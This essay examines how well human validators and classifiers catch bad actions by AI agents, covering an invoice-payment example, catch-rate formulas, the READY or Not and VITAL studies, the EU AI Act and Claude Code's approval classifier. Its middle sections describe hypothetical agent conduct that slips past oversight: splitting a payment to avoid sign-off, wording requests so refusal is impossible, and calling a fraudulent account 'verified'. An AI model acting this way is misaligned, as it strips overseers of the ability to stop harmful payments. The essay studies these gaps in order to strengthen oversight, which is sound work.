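Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a "human in the loop" to several fields with different aims. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm, while in the debate over autonomous weapons, the person is there to authorize consequential actions. Consultancies also recommend human oversight to establish who is accountable. A firm might therefore want sign-off to make somebody responsible, to keep a decision under human authority, or to catch errors, and the catch rate measures only the last of these.

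A signed record shows who approved a payment, but it is only fair to hold that person responsible if they could have found the problem. To check this, an experienced colleague can review bad payments that validators approved, using the same screen and time limit. If the colleague approves most of them too, whoever designed the process is responsible.

Authority matters most when there is no clear right answer. Suppose a firm is disputing a late delivery with a supplier, and the agent proposes paying in full to preserve the relationship. A careful person might agree or refuse, so the firm can't use this request as a planted test item. But the firm can check whether the person who decides has the power to settle the dispute, hears about it early enough to change the outcome, and can stop the payment by refusing. Even a validator with an excellent catch rate has little authority if the head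 of sales can overrule every refusal.

### How many bad actions get through

For catching errors, the firm can calculate how many bad actions it should expect to miss. Let *N* be the number of requests, *p* the prevalence, *s* the share of bad requests that the system sends to a person, and *c* the catch rate on those requests. Then:

bad actions that get through = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

In the earlier examples, every payment request reached a validator. Suppose now that the agent pays some invoices without asking, so only 14 of the 20 bad requests (70%) reach a validator each month. If validators caught 13.6% of those, as the people who tested Claude Code did, about 18 of the 20 bad payments would still get through.

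| Share of bad requests sent to a person | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.6 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 18.1 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 4.0 | 0 |

If validators catch very little, sending them more requests hardly helps. If they catch 80% of the bad requests they review, the number that get through falls by more than half when they review all the bad requests instead of 70% of them.

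The firm can also start from the number of bad payments it is willing to accept, *L*, and work out the catch rate it needs:

*c* = (1 − *L*/(*N* × *p*)) / *s*

To let no more than eight bad requests through on average, the validators would have to catch 86% of those they see. A limit of five would require them to catch 107%, which is impossible, so the firm would have to send more of the bad requests for review or make the agent produce fewer.

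Sending validators fewer requests can still make sense if they then read each one more carefully. Validators who see all 20 bad requests and catch 50% of them stop ten payments. If the system sends them only 70% of the bad requests, or 14, they need to catch about 71% of those to stop the same number. A firm that cuts the number of reviews should therefore measure the catch rate again, on the kinds of bad requests that validators still see.

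### Requests that nobody sees or that leave out a choice

A planted item tests whether the validator gives the right answer to a request, but not whether the agent should have asked about something else. Suppose a firm requires sign-off for payments above $10,000, and the agent pays a $12,000 invoice in three instalments of $4,000. The validator could miss this payment entirely because it was never sent for sign-off, even if they catch every planted item.

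Users can also reduce the share of actions they see. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed it to run any shell command without asking. Another 43% had approved whole programming languages, such as any Python code, which in practice is almost the same. Even if these users answer the remaining prompts carefully, a dangerous command can run without a prompt.

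The wording of a request can have a similar effect. If the agent asks "Pay this invoice today or on Friday?", both answers lead to payment, and a validator who suspects fraud has no way to reject it. An agent could also describe a new account number as "verified" because it matches the number on the fraudulent invoice. A planted item in the firm's standard format would not reveal either problem, because the person who wrote it chose the question and described the payment fairly.

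Covert tests with fake invoices sent from outside can also cover these earlier steps if the firm counts how many invoices lead to a request for sign-off. If the agent requests sign-off for 35 of 50, the estimated share is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 56% to 81%. Someone should also check whether the requests contain the relevant facts and offer a way to refuse. The payment gateway would have to block all 50 payments, including any the agent tries to make without asking.

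### How human accuracy limits the whole system

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much human review AI agents would need to reach a given level of reliability, meaning the share of cases that end with the right result, whether the agent or a person decides. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had sixteen AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems also stated how confident they were.

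The researchers accepted an answer if the system's confidence was above a threshold and assumed that all other answers went to a human reviewer. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower limit of its 95% confidence bound, not just its average, reached the target.

No human reviewers took part. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer. If the agent is right on a share *a* of the cases it handles alone, people get a share *h* of reviewed cases right, and *e* is the share sent to people, then:

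reliability = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *h*

No system can do better than its reviewers if the agent is less accurate than they are. Less accurate reviewers also create more work, because each review improves the result by less. For a target *Y*, the share that people must review is:

*e* = (*Y* − *a*) / (*h* − *a*)

Suppose the agent is right on 70% of the cases it handles alone, and the target for all cases is 76%. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would have to review 30% of cases to reach the target, or 60% if they are right only 80% of the time. This calculation assumes that the agent's accuracy on the remaining cases stays at 70%, but it usually changes as the agent hands over the cases it is unsure about.

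Chatrath and colleagues' full calculation covered 31 reliability targets for each of the 16 systems. When they lowered the assumed success of human review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. The highest target that any system could reach while still handling some cases alone was 77.5%. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, people would have had to review every case.

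The results also show that the accuracy human reviewers need depends on the agent. The table gives the lowest review success rate at which the chosen threshold would still have met a 76% target.

| AI system | Share of cases sent to people | Lowest review success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | none would be enough |

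Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8% in the first half of the cases. Sonnet 5 needed less human review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. GLM-5.2 decided so many cases without review that even perfect reviewers could not have raised the lower confidence limit for accuracy to 76%.

A reviewer who approves every answer still "succeeds" whenever the agent was right, so review success is different from a catch rate. Sonnet 5 was right on 83.7% of the half of cases where it was more confident, which implies about 61% on the other half. If reviewers of that other half never changed a right answer to a wrong one, they would have to find and correct 74% of the wrong answers to reach 90% review success, and 48% to reach 80%. The assumption of 90% is therefore demanding, given how many errors people missed in experiments with coding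 and web-browsing agents.

The method would also be vulnerable to fraud, because an agent that asks for review only when it is unsure may pay a convincing fake invoice.

### A catch rate is not enough to judge detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker treat effective human oversight as a signal-detection problem, because a validator who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. They separate people's sensitivity to errors from their criterion for reporting one, as does the research on why people miss rare targets.

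The best criterion depends on the costs. Suppose a missed bad payment costs the firm $8,000 and a false refusal costs $200, because the supplier is paid late and somebody has to sort out the problem. A validator should then refuse a payment if the chance that it is bad exceeds 200/8,200, or about 2.4%. The table shows the monthly cost if validators see all 2,000 requests. It uses the standard model, in which the evidence for good and bad requests follows two normal curves of equal width.

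| Validator | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | $160,000 |
| Sensitivity 1, best criterion | 34% | 8.0% | $137,000 |
| Sensitivity 2.5, too lenient | 68% | 2.0% | $59,000 |
| Sensitivity 2.5, best criterion | 81% | 5.3% | $51,000 |
| Sensitivity 2.5, too strict | 90% | 10.0% | $56,000 |

The validator with the highest catch rate is not the cheapest. But the cost differences among the three validators with a sensitivity of 2.5 are small compared with the $86,000 difference between the best criterion at that sensitivity and the best at a sensitivity of 1. Showing the usual account number next to the new one should raise sensitivity. Warning validators that they will be in trouble if they miss a fraud may mostly make them refuse more good payments.

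The same reasoning suggests that encouraging Claude Code's testers to refuse more often would not have been enough. If they refused about 3% of safe prompts, as Claude Code's users did, their sensitivity was only about 0.8, and they would have had to refuse about half of the safe commands to catch 80% of the dangerous ones. But this calculation treats all the testers as alike, and it would be misleading if a careful minority made most of the refusals.

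Langer, Baum and Schlicker also apply their account to unfair outputs, which requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. For example, an agent might pay every supplier the right amount to the right account, but pay large suppliers early and small ones late. A validator can't reliably report this as an error until the firm has decided whether it is one, and even then a single request may not show the pattern.

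### Human review as a control that needs its own tests

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a framework for checking AI agents that help develop drugs. They work at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, the research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine. They treat human review as a safety control that a company must validate along with the rest of the system.

A company first scores an agent's risk without counting any human review. The score multiplies the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 to 10, by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand, and how they could affect patients. In one of Burugupalli and colleagues' examples, a system that helps design clinical trials scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, which is "very high", even though people must approve its assumptions and the final design. The company can count human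 approval later, when it assesses the remaining risk. This order makes sense because a company that started by assuming that review works might never test it.

Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has "sufficient information, authority and temporal opportunity" to prevent or contain the harm. A reviewer at the end of a process might reject an absurd recommendation but have no way of knowing that the agent failed to retrieve an important record at the start. Approval at the start, though, may give the reviewer little control over what the agent does next. A company should therefore test whether the reviewer can still see and stop each kind of failure at the point where they step in.

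Burugupalli and colleagues' framework, like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, sets no minimum catch rate. Nobody has yet shown that the framework improves oversight. They describe the numbers in their risk score as illustrative, and when they tried a narrower range of values, three of their four example systems dropped into a lower risk category. They plan to test the framework on three to five agents over 12 to 18 months, partly by measuring the share of known failures it detects.

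### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online edition of the Act, gives the text as amended in July 2026. Oversight must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

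- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system safely.

An agent that pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but the list is still a useful check on an approval process. It sets out what people must be able to do, but not how often they must succeed. A company could give its staff all five abilities and still find that they catch only one bad request in seven. It is unclear whether a court would call that effective oversight. Paragraph 2 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimize risks, which gives a regulator some reason to ask for evidence that it does so. The Commission is also due to publish guidelines on this part of the Act, which could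 be more detailed.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing people in a crowd by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

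Because both people must confirm a match, either can block it, but the Act does not require anyone to measure how often both make the same mistake.

As of December 2026, none of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

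### Can a requirement for human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that a rule requiring human oversight offers little protection if people can't reliably find an algorithm's mistakes. But the rule makes the algorithm look safer, so a government may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. Chatrath and colleagues cite Green for the point that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking.

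The invoice firm could have the same problem. At a catch rate of 13.6%, its validators would stop about three of the 20 bad payments a month, while halving the agent's error rate would prevent ten. But because a person approves every payment, managers may feel less pressure to fix the agent, and a bank or auditor may ask fewer questions.

Green's concern is that the promise of human oversight affects whether an organization uses the system at all. If everything else stayed the same, a defender of oversight could correctly reply that stopping three bad payments is better than stopping none, and that dropping the requirement would not by itself lead anyone to build a better agent. How often the promise changes an organization's decision is hard to measure, since nobody can observe what the same organization would have done without it.

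Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. That would make tests with planted items more important. An agency whose reviewers caught 13.6% of the planted items could not use human approval as its main argument that the system was safe.

### Should people or software do the routine checks?

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to improve human review. They argue that nobody can list every possible failure of an agent in advance, because agents are built to handle tasks their developers did not foresee. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions as it works. They acknowledge that people currently do this badly, but blame much of the problem on approval prompts that are too frequent and contain too little explanation. They also warn that careless approvals could make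 later agents worse, because developers often train models on people's responses.

Anthropic has taken the opposite approach with Claude Code, where a classifier now makes most routine approvals by default. Its main argument is that people can't give proper attention to dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's performance stayed the same however long the session lasted. In the company's March tests, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff.

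The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so Anthropic argues that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. This design removes one source of error that human validators face, since a person who approves payments usually reads a summary that the agent wrote.

Software can also check every request. In the invoice example, an automatic check that stopped 80% of all bad payments would leave four a month. Validators with the same catch rate would leave about nine, because they see only 70% of the bad requests. Comparing account numbers and looking for duplicate invoices are good checks to automate, since the right answer is usually clear.

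Automatic checks are weaker at judging whether a person has agreed to something. They can look for evidence that someone with the right authority consented, but they can't consent on that person's behalf. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. In one example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

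Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and notes that users reject plans far more often than single actions. A plan is also closer to the decisions people may want to keep for themselves, such as whether to pay a supplier during a dispute. The invoice firm would then let software check the details of all 2,000 payments and ask employees about the few that need judgement.

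As in the call centres, those employees might get too little practice with ordinary invoices to notice what is odd about a difficult one. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described this problem as an irony of automation.

It is uncertain how well people would do in this reduced role. Before the firm hands the routine checks to software, it could plant bad plans among the real ones and count how many its employees refuse. One such plan could be to move a supplier to monthly automatic payments just after the supplier's account number has changed.
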